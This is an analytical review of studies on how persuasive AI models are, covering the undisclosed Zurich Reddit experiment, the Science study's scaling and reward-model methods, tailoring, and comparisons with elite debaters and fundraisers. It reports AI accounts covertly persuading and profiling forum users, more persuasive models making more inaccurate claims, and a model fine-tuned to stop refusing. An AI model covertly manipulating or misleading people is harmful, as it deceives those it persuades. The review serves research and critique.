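A team at the University of Zurich tested the same question on the live forum without telling its members. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's extended abstract, describes how AI-run accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. Software drafted 16 replies to each post with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, or with a specially trained GPT-4o. Another model judged the drafts in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner.

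| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to the poster | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Trained on past winning comments | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | – | – |

"Experts" here are users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. Training on successful comments made the replies less persuasive than the generic ones, so specialised training does not always help.

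The 98th percentile in this table and the 80th to 90th in OpenAI's test measure different things. OpenAI compared single replies, and bystanders with no opinion at stake graded them. The Zurich team compared the average success rate of its accounts with the success rates of individual users, and the people whose opinions were being challenged decided what counted as a success. The team also posted the best of 16 drafts.

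The performance of generic AI comments in the Zurich result is at the 99th percentile on one measure but about the 57th on the other. To get the second figure, we pair a random generic AI comment with a random human one, call the comment with a delta the winner, and count ties as half a win. The AI comment then wins only about 57% of the time, because most comments of either kind earn no delta.

The Zurich percentile is also near its ceiling. Tailored replies already beat 99.4% of users, so doubling their success rate to 36% could raise the percentile by at most 0.6 points. Because the team pooled several models, its results measure overall performance but don't provide a scaling curve.

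The success rates themselves are uncertain because the team discarded every post that its author later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. The rates are too high if people who kept their original opinion were more likely to delete their posts, and too low if persuaded people were. The team randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI reply, but did not randomize between AI and human replies. Reddit users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to spend.

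#### Ethical objections

The most basic objection is that nobody on the forum agreed to take part. People came to argue with other people, and the researchers used undisclosed AI accounts to try to change their opinions on real questions. For the tailored replies, a model also read each poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The posts were public, but the people who wrote them had not agreed to let a research team build profiles of them and use those profiles to persuade them.

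The team pointed out that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, that a researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted, and that the team had promised to inform the community afterwards. It also had a scientific reason for secrecy, since paid volunteers who know they are being watched may behave differently. But checking comments for harm is no substitute for consent, and telling people after four months gives them no chance to refuse. According to the team, no user ever said they suspected that AI had written the comments, so members could not protect themselves by objecting at the time.

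A year earlier, Anthropic had written that studying persuasion "in the wild" might require experiments with AI-generated disinformation campaigns, and had judged the risk of real harm unacceptable. The Zurich comments were arguments on a debating forum and not a disinformation campaign, but they were hard to justify for a similar reason, since the people who read them did not know they were in an experiment. In the 24-model experiment, by contrast, participants gave informed consent before they read anything, and the researchers debriefed them at the end.

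## Conversation and personal tailoring: what they add

A model that writes a single 200-word message can't answer objections or learn about its reader. If that restriction hid differences between models, letting people reply should make the models more persuasive and widen the gaps between them. Telling the model about the person might do the same.

### A conversation compared with a message

The largest test is a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, the team collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Participants answered three questions about a policy issue on a scale from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and then talked with one of 19 models. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

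Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

| Model | Effect of the message | Extra effect of a conversation | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | 2.94 pp | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 pp | 3.60 pp | 52% |

The published figures for GPT-4o do not quite agree, because 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, but the gain is clear on either percentage. A message moved people by 6 or 7 points on average, and a conversation moved similar people by 9 or 10. People can therefore be moved further than a good message moves them.

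It is less clear whether conversation also widens the gaps between models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation may benefit more from scale than single messages do. But only one model wrote the single messages in each experiment, so they could not draw a separate scaling curve for each format.

Conversation raises the scaling curve, but nobody has shown that it makes the curve steeper. The 2024 experiment on messages found a gain of 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters. In conversation, models with the same post-training gained 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute, which depends on both parameters and training text. If the amount of text stays the same, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute and a gain of 1.83 pp. If the text grows in proportion, it means a hundred times the compute and a gain of 3.7 pp. The slope for conversation could therefore be shallower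 or steeper than the slope for messages. The message experiment also included models with only 70 million parameters, whose garbled text probably made its curve steeper.

A conversation also contains more text than a short message. In similar experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in August 2025 and 757 in November. Part of the advantage of conversation may come from people reading three times as much, rather than from the exchange itself. Comparing conversation with a long written argument with the same content would separate these causes, but the *Science* study did not include such an argument.

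### Interaction without extra content

Argyle and colleagues came closer to testing the exchange on its own. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's own position in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
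- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing

The treatments generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct argument had similar effects. The interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on immigration attitudes, although Argyle and colleagues had predicted that it would work best and the generic message worst.

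The size of the study may explain some of the conflict with the *Science* result. Argyle and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 pp, so they should have seen the gain if a conversation always adds about 3 pp. But if a conversation adds 41 to 52% to a message's effect, the expected gain on an effect of 2.5 to 4 pp is only 1.0 to 2.1 pp, which they could easily have missed.

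The content of the arguments probably matters more. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence, then compared the summaries by computer. The wording of the texts differed clearly between treatments, but the arguments were largely the same. Participants in the conversations could engage more deeply with those arguments, but they heard few new ones. Their sessions also lasted only a few seconds to a few minutes.

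Conversation may work mainly by giving a model time to present more material. That would explain both results, since a nine-minute conversation leaves room for more material than a 200-word message, whereas a brief exchange of familiar arguments adds little. The interview performed poorly, which fits this explanation because GPT-4 offered no arguments of its own there. In the *Science* study, conversations that contained more factual claims also tended to persuade more.

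Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, examined whether interaction helps AI more than it helps human persuaders. They combined 12 comparisons between AI and people from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Taken alone, whether the format was interactive made no significant difference to how persuasive AI was relative to people.

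In a statistical model that also adjusted for the subject and the type of AI, single messages put AI at a large disadvantage of about half a standard deviation. But the model estimates six quantities from only 12 results. It also implies that the GPT-3 generation was more persuasive than the GPT-4 generation, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may fit chance patterns in the data.

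Averaged over all 12 comparisons, AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a percentage point, with an interval from about −1.2 to 2.3. This near-zero average is only weak evidence that AI and people run into the same receiver limit, because a shared limit should bring the two together in every study. The results varied much more than chance would explain, with AI doing clearly better than people in some settings and worse in others. The literature search also ended in May 2025, so the average is of little use for judging later models.

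### Model size and developers' training

In the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the relationship between compute and persuasion depended on which models they included. They trained each open-weight model for conversation on the same 100,000 examples, while the developers of the commercial models had used their own undisclosed methods.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
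|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 pp | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Same post-training | 1.83 pp | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 pp | −1.18 to 1.85 |

With post-training held constant, larger models were reliably more persuasive, up to the largest tested, at 405 billion parameters. Among the developers' own models, the curve was nearly flat. Someone who plotted only the best-known commercial models could conclude that persuasion had reached a limit.

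The results for individual models in the third experiment suggest a different cause. These are the effects without any extra training for persuasion, with outside estimates of compute:

| Model | Estimated compute relative to GPT-4o | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 pp |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.05 pp |

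The March version of GPT-4o reached 11.76 points, so neither the participants nor the test format capped persuasion at about 10. The larger models stopped at 9 or 10.5 because they were less persuasive as their developers had released them. That was a limit of the models, and a temporary one, since OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o over about seven months were enough to pass it.

Across all conditions, the gap between the two versions was 3.5 percentage points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore conclude that future gains are more likely to come from post-training than from larger models. OpenAI has not said what it changed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the gap came from a general improvement or a change in style.

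### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

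The gain from this method depends on how well the reward model predicts persuasion and on how much the drafts differ. If the effects of the drafts follow a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing among 12 is

gain = 1.63 × correlation between score and true effect × standard deviation of the drafts' effects

With 20 drafts, as in the team's third experiment, the figure rises only from 1.63 to 1.87. Extra drafts therefore help less than a better reward model or more varied drafts would.

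In the open-weight models, choosing replies this way added 2.32 pp to an average effect of 7.3 pp. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 to about 9 pp. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used roughly 50 times as much training compute. A group with little computing power could therefore build a strong persuader from a model that anyone can download.

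The commercial models gained only 0.63 pp on average, from a starting point of 9.8 pp. This could mean that people were approaching a limit, or that the reward model had little to choose from, since the team suggests that these models produced more uniform drafts. With uniform drafts, the formula predicts a small gain even if people could be persuaded much further.

Training the open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues raised their persuasive effect by only 0.26 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

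Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found almost the reverse. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests for persuasive text. They then trained it to imitate the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study. Finally, they used preference optimization to train it to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim. In the experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation.

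Imitation training made the model more persuasive than conspiracy training alone, by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimization added only 0.03, which was not significant.

The different starting points could explain why imitation helped in one study and not in the other. A model just trained on text from conspiracy websites has more to learn from well-written arguments than one already trained for conversation. The data for judging persuasiveness also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues had tens of thousands of conversations, while Dalmiere and colleagues relied on Anthropic's ratings, which came from only three readers per argument.

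The 2026 experiment was also small, with about 167 people in each of five groups. A comparison between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from preference optimization. GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text, although similar models have clearly changed opinions in much larger experiments. The study is therefore weak evidence that any kind of training has stopped helping.

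### Prompts and the combined maximum

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight prompts. The basic prompt told the model to persuade, and the information prompt told it to argue with facts and evidence. Others had it tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or listen at length before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. The information prompt did best, and the next best added only 1.37 percentage points to the effect of the basic prompt. The prompts for moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic one.

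The team looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects to estimate the most that someone could achieve by combining model, prompt, training and personal details. The machine-learning method predicted each conversation's effect without using that conversation, to keep luck from inflating the result.

The average effect of these conversations was 15.9 pp. Among people who had initially disagreed, it was 26.5 pp in the preprint and 26.1 pp in the journal version, but both versions report a 74.3% increase over a typical combination, which matches 26.5 pp.

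The 15.9 pp figure is the best result among the combinations tested, not an upper limit on persuasion. The reward model chose only among replies written under a single prompt, so it could not switch from facts to a story when a story would have worked better. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that a reward model able to switch between strategies would do better.

More persuasive systems were often less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version. With the information prompt, 62% of the March version's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the 500 most promising conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

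Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the team told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker ones. A persuasion curve does not measure accuracy, so two equally persuasive models can differ greatly in how often they mislead people.

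### Frontier models in late 2025

Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people and four of the most advanced models at the time. The chatbots argued against each person's view on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. The experiment measured the share of people who were on the chatbot's side, so its results are not comparable with average shifts on a 0–100 scale.

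Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised that share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive.

Their experiments support that conclusion only indirectly, because neither included both an older and a newer model from the same developer. Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it can serve as a common reference point. The table shows each other model's lead over Grok 4 on the minimum wage.

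| Developer | August 2025 model | Lead over Grok 4 | November 2025 model | Lead over Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.2 pp | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 pp |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.4 pp | Gemini 3 | 2.9 pp |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | −1.0 pp | GPT-5 | 3.8 pp |

All three developers' newer models did better against Grok 4 than their older ones had, as Chen and colleagues' conclusion predicts. But each change has a margin of error of up to about 5 points. The experiments also differed in who took part, and in August the chatbots argued only against a higher minimum wage, whereas in November they argued for or against it, depending on the participant's view.

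Grok 4 is a counterexample to a simple link between general capability and persuasiveness. It was the least persuasive of the four models in November, although Chen and colleagues note that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 model on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

The choice of prompt could reverse the ranking. Chen and colleagues used both a plain request to persuade and the information prompt from the *Science* study.

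| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. These estimates are imprecise, but GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the information prompt in August, when the sample was about twice as large. If researchers had used only the information prompt, poor elicitation could have made OpenAI's progress look like a plateau or even a decline.

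Chen and colleagues offer a possible reason for the drop. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 often urged people to take action, such as contacting a politician. These appeals were associated with larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers was not. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so a model may have urged action more often when the person already seemed receptive.

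The chatbot's advantage over human persuaders in the August experiment is also partly due to the format. The human advocate appeared in a 30- to 60-second video and could not respond to viewers, while a typical chatbot conversation ran to seven turns. The comparison shows that a chatbot can outperform a campaign advertisement, but not that it would outperform the same advocate in conversation.

### Personalization

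Fears about personalized political messages grew after 2016, when the company Cambridge Analytica became known for claims that it had used personal data to influence voters in Britain and the United States. A language model could go further by writing a separate argument for each reader.

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization. They put the person's initial rating and written explanation into the model's instructions. They trained models on conversations that included this information and nine further details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI. They also gave all of this information to the reward model that chose the replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

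Argyle and colleagues found no significant difference between tailored and generic messages. Their study could not have detected a gain as small as 0.43 pp, so the two studies are consistent.

One well-known experiment seems to show a much larger effect. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Dalmiere and colleagues report that GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% when it received personal information about its opponent, and that the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than for a human debater without such information. These figures appear to be the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 64.4%.

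Dalmiere and colleagues convert the odds into a standardised effect:

effect = ln(1.812) × √3 / π = 0.33 standard deviations

If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 8 pp, or nearly 20 times the gain in the *Science* study. But the comparison changes both the persuader and the information available, so some of the 8 pp may be due to GPT-4 arguing better than the people did, even without a profile.

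The effect of tailoring alone is the difference between GPT-4 with a profile and GPT-4 without one. The experiment included both conditions, but with few participants. Hölbling and colleagues list 300 for the comparison between people and tailored GPT-4, and another 300 for the comparison between people and untailored GPT-4. If half of each 300 debated GPT-4, and individual answers lie about 20 points from the average after adjustment for starting opinions, the experiment could reliably detect a benefit from tailoring only if it exceeded about 6.5 pp. It could not distinguish a true benefit of half a point from chance variation.

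Tailoring may also work better outside politics. Dalmiere and colleagues cite four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024), in which personalized messages from ChatGPT influenced people significantly more than generic ones did on subjects such as exercise and charitable giving. People may have less settled views on those subjects, or their personal motives may matter more.

#### Why the effects are small

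Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose half the population moves by 10 points after hearing argument A and 8 after hearing argument B, and the other half moves by 8 and 10. Giving everyone the same argument produces an average of 9. Perfect tailoring produces 10, a gain of only 1 point. If a profile identifies the better argument for 70% of people, the average is

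0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4

and the gain is 0.4 points, close to the *Science* result. If everyone preferred argument A, even a perfect profile would add nothing.

People seem to respond alike. When Argyle and colleagues divided participants by their initial opinions, some groups moved further than others, but within each group the four treatments generally did not differ significantly. Hackenburg and colleagues also interpret their small effect as support for theories in which most people respond to the same message in similar ways. This similarity would be a property of the audience, which a more capable model could not change.

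The effect of tailoring may also be small because the profiles gave the model too little information. Age, education and party affiliation reveal little about which argument for a housing policy would convince a particular person. The participant's own explanation of their view should reveal more, but it came from a single text box. A small effect caused by too little information would be a format limit.

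The models may also make poor use of the personal information they have. Argyle and colleagues found that the tailored and generic messages contained much the same arguments in different words. Rephrasing the usual arguments for a young Democrat does not test whether young Democrats would prefer different ones. Better models might choose their arguments more skilfully, and the gain from tailoring would then grow with capability.

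Conversation may make a profile unnecessary. When someone says that they worry about rent, the chatbot can talk about rent even without a profile. Both groups in the *Science* study talked with a chatbot that could respond this way, so the 0.43 pp is only what a profile adds to such a conversation. This cannot be the whole explanation, because neither Argyle and colleagues nor Hackenburg and Margetts found a benefit from tailoring single messages, where the model has no replies to learn from.

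#### What remains untested

All these profiles were brief compared with what a personal assistant could learn from months of private conversations. The Zurich experiment on Reddit drew on somewhat more material, yet its tailored replies did little better than its generic ones. But public comments may reveal less than private conversations about health, money or family. Argyle and colleagues also suggest that personal information might matter more when it helps a persuader form a bond with someone, and a single short session can hardly test this.

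A system could also choose a different strategy for each person. One prompt in the *Science* study let the model pick freely among the strategies, but that prompt worked less well than the information prompt. This tested only the model's own judgement, and none of these studies trained a system on past results to decide who should hear facts and who should hear a story.

The *Science* study also assigned issues at random, while a real campaign can choose whom to approach and about what. That choice could matter more than the wording. In a typical conversation, people who initially disagreed moved 5.8 percentage points further than participants as a whole. Some of this gap exists because they had more room to move, but the full gap is more than ten times what personalization added.

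## Information rate: why AI passed the best human persuaders

Another way to look for a receiver limit is to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. If champion debaters, professional fundraisers and AI systems all reached the same maximum effect, the limit would probably come from the people they were talking to. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues argued that AI could instead overtake even elite human persuaders, because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly during a conversation.

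Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Across 18,978 conversations, persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people. The first three experiments covered ten British policy issues, including the monarchy, the state pension age and assisted suicide. Software matched each participant live with a human or an AI persuader without revealing which. All the AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the information prompt from the 2025 experiments.

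### Five groups of human persuaders

For a baseline, the team recruited 132 ordinary online workers as persuaders. It then held a four-round tournament among another 1,154 workers and selected 87 better persuaders from roughly the top tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

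Later, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. A coaching tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
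| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

Adding each lead to the human effect gives AI an effect of about 13 pp in the first four comparisons and about 14 pp in the last. AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups.

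The team also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because each coached debater had one from before coaching and one from after. The highest estimate, 9.9 pp for a coached debater, was 4.0 pp below AI's.

That comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because each person held few conversations (about 25 for a coached debater). If individual answers typically lie 20 points from the average, an estimate from 25 conversations has a margin of error of about 8 pp. The statistical model therefore pulls every estimate towards the average for that person's group, which makes extreme values rare. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above AI's by enough to pass a one-sided 5% test. If everyone had really been as persuasive as AI, about 16 would have passed by luck. So people who can match AI in this setting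 must be uncommon, but the data cannot rule out a rare exception.

### Why 10 points was not the receivers' limit

Without the AI results, the human figures would look like a plateau. The effect rises from 4.7 pp for untrained workers to 7.2 pp for tournament winners and 8.3 pp for elite debaters. Eight hours of coaching then add only about 1 pp, which is not statistically significant, and no persuader's estimate exceeds 10 pp. It would have been reasonable to conclude that 15 minutes of argument can shift British adults' policy views by at most about 10 pp.

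The AI results rule that out, because the models moved the same kind of people by 13 or 14 percentage points on the same issues.

The true limit could be only slightly above 14 pp or far higher. The best combinations in the 2025 experiments reached 15.9 pp, although on different issues, so there is no particular reason to think that 14 pp is the most people can be persuaded.

### Holding AI to human speed

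The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one. AI averaged 294 words and began responding in under a second. To test whether this difference mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of AI that had to roughly match the debaters' length and pace, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply.

The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the team reset the requested length every day to bring the running average towards the target. For instance, if a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, the team would have requested 42 from then on. The models' message length therefore matched the debaters' on average, but not in each message.

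With these restrictions, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. The difference was 0.0 pp, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Unconstrained AI beat constrained AI by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5). Both versions of AI averaged about 6.5 turns, so people didn't leave the slower conversations early.

Coached debaters and AI models are very different persuaders, but they were about equally persuasive once they had similar time and space. The throughput test therefore shows that a shared restriction on the message, such as a length of 200 words, can produce a tie. In the 24-model experiment, the tie between the best models and the human writers seemed to be evidence for a receiver limit, but a shared restriction could also explain it.

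The test may not have elicited the models' full persuasive ability. Nobody had trained them to persuade in 50 words, while the debaters had practised on the same task and studied their own results. A model trained for brevity might have beaten the debaters.

### Number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it delivers. They used software to measure claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader made in a conversation. Unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, while constrained AI made about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, a straight-line fit to the logarithm of claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89).

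The relationship has the same form as the logarithmic scaling laws:

effect = a + b × log₂(claims)

Doubling the number of claims raises log₂(claims) by 1, so each doubling adds b percentage points. We can estimate b roughly from the two versions of AI. Going from 12 claims to 37 is 1.6 doublings and came with a gain of 4.2 pp, or about 2.6 pp per doubling. At that rate, ten extra claims add 2.3 pp to a conversation that has 12 and only 0.9 pp to one that has 37.

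A logarithmic curve fits this comparison better than a constant gain per claim. In the 2025 experiments, conversations averaged 5.6 claims, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 percentage points (pp). At that rate, the 25-claim difference between constrained and unconstrained AI would correspond to a gain of 7.5 pp, nearly twice what the team observed. The two studies used different models and issues, so the mismatch is only suggestive.

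#### What the randomisation covers

People were randomly assigned to constrained or unconstrained AI, so the 4.2 pp difference is a causal effect of the restrictions. But the restrictions changed both the length and the speed of the replies, and shorter replies contain less explanation, fewer examples and fewer answers to objections, as well as fewer claims. The number of claims was not randomized separately, so its effect can't be isolated.

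People's ratings of their conversation partner fit the information account. When the AI was constrained, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of feeling understood and enjoyment fell by 6 or 7 points, and people found the AI more human. People gave these ratings after the conversation, though, so changing their minds may have led them to rate the arguments as stronger.

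The R² of 0.89 describes averages over hundreds of conversations, so it does not mean that the number of claims explains 89% of why one person moves further than another. The conditions also differed in many ways besides the number of claims, including whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. To test whether this difference mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added an indicator for human persuaders to the statistical model. After they adjusted for the number of claims, being human changed the effect by −0.9 pp when the data excluded constrained AI and by +1.4 pp when the data included it. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

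The tie between constrained AI and the coached debaters is hard to explain by the number of claims alone. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies that the coached debaters made about 4.6. Constrained AI made about 12. At 2.6 pp per doubling, constrained AI should have won by 3.6 pp. Even the shallower slope between coached debaters and unconstrained AI, about 1.4 pp per doubling, predicts a lead of 1.9 pp, which is slightly outside the interval around the observed tie.

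The total amount of text fits the results better than the number of claims does. Multiplying words per reply by turns gives roughly 290 words per conversation for the coached debaters, 330 for constrained AI and 1,900 for unconstrained AI. The debaters and constrained AI, which tied, wrote about the same amount, even though the AI made more than twice as many claims. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or explained them better. The evidence that throughput matters is stronger than the evidence that it matters because of the number of claims.

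The 2025 experiments leave a similar gap. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned prompts and training methods, and those that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. They estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. However, choosing replies with a reward model added only 1.15 claims to the open-weight models' conversations but raised the models' persuasive effect by 2.32 pp. At 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims account for about 0.35 pp of that gain. The reward model must mostly have picked replies that were more persuasive for other reasons.

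#### Removing the facts

A more direct test is to stop the AI from using facts, which *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did with conspiracy theories. In its first experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then talked with GPT-4, which tried to change their minds. Telling GPT-4 to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument substantially weakened its effect on their beliefs. None of the other changes tested had this result, including telling people in advance that the AI would try to persuade them and presenting the conversation as a debate.

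One of those changes was an instruction to keep replies as short as possible. It halved their length and cut the number of claims by about a third, without a clear loss of persuasion. In a second experiment with 903 people, a single tailored message was also about as persuasive as a full dialogue. Facts therefore seem necessary for this kind of persuasion, but a large number of them may not be.

This is compatible with the logarithmic fit. At 2.6 pp per doubling, a third fewer claims would reduce the effect by about 1.5 pp, and Costello and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a halving of the whole effect. The task is also different. Someone who believes in a conspiracy because of two or three pieces of supposed evidence may need only two or three good answers to change their mind, whereas an opinion on immigration rests on many considerations, and no single fact settles it.

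#### More claims from newer models

If information drives persuasion, newer models may keep getting more persuasive in conversation by supplying more of it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a newer model using a persuasion prompt and 60 issue positions from the 2025 study. The chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. According to the paper, the newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison was not controlled. The earlier figure is also an average over many conditions, some of which used small models or prompts that discouraged factual argument.

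The increase per conversation was smaller, from 5.6 claims to about 8.5 (0.6 doublings), because the newer conversations contained fewer messages. A test with 200-word messages would hide most of such an improvement because a longer list of facts would not fit.

The count includes false claims as well as true ones. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

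### Reading as the next limit

An AI model can write faster than anyone can read, so reading speed may be the next limit. Unconstrained AI sent about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, which would take about 8 minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, leaving about 6 for thinking and typing. Twice as much text would take 16 minutes to read, longer than the median conversation.

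If the logarithmic fit continues to hold at 2.6 pp per doubling, raising the effect from 14 pp to 20 pp would take 2.3 doublings, to about 180 claims. Unconstrained AI used about 52 words per claim, so 180 claims would fill some 9,400 words and take 39 minutes to read. Constrained AI used about 27 words per claim, but 180 claims would still take about 20 minutes. People would also have to absorb the claims, and many would skim.

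Increasingly capable models could therefore produce a flat curve in a 14-minute test, even if each model had more relevant facts to offer than the last. Part of that plateau would be a format limit, because people could read more in a longer conversation. The rest would be a receiver limit, because people will only sit through, and can only take in, so much argument about the pension age. Models could still improve by choosing better facts instead of more of them. No experiment has yet varied the number of claims while holding length fixed, or raised the number high enough to see where the gains stop.

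### Donations

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with an AI about an unrelated topic. The researchers prompted Claude to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

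In one version of the paper, AI increased donations over the control group by 21.3 pp of the bonus and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pp. In another, the increases were 17.2 pp and 6.4 pp. One percentage point is one penny per person, so AI raised about 17 to 21 pence more per person than the control conversation, roughly three times the canvassers' gain. That ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers runs from 0 to 12.8 pp. The direct comparison is more precise, with AI beating the canvassers by 10.8 pp (interval 6.4 to 15.1) in the version with the lower figures. More people gave something after talking with AI, and those who gave donated more.

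Linch objects that the paper overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. By comparison, AppcoUK raised its £824,297 from 22,583 donors, about £36.50 each. Participants were also deciding whether to give away part of a bonus they had just received, and someone giving away 60 pence of it has no reason to check a bank balance or ask a partner. The experiment shows that AI's advantage extends beyond answers on a slider, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could talk people into a large gift, a monthly payment or a bad investment.

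The donation result also provides little evidence about information rate. The team did not test a slowed-down AI on donations, and earlier research had found information-dense conversations less effective at getting people to take political action. Participants rated AI above the canvassers on all seven routes to giving that the team measured, including helping people plan their donation and building commitment step by step, although the prompt had asked for only one. AI may have raised more money for reasons unrelated to the number of facts it gave.

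### Text, strangers and paid participants

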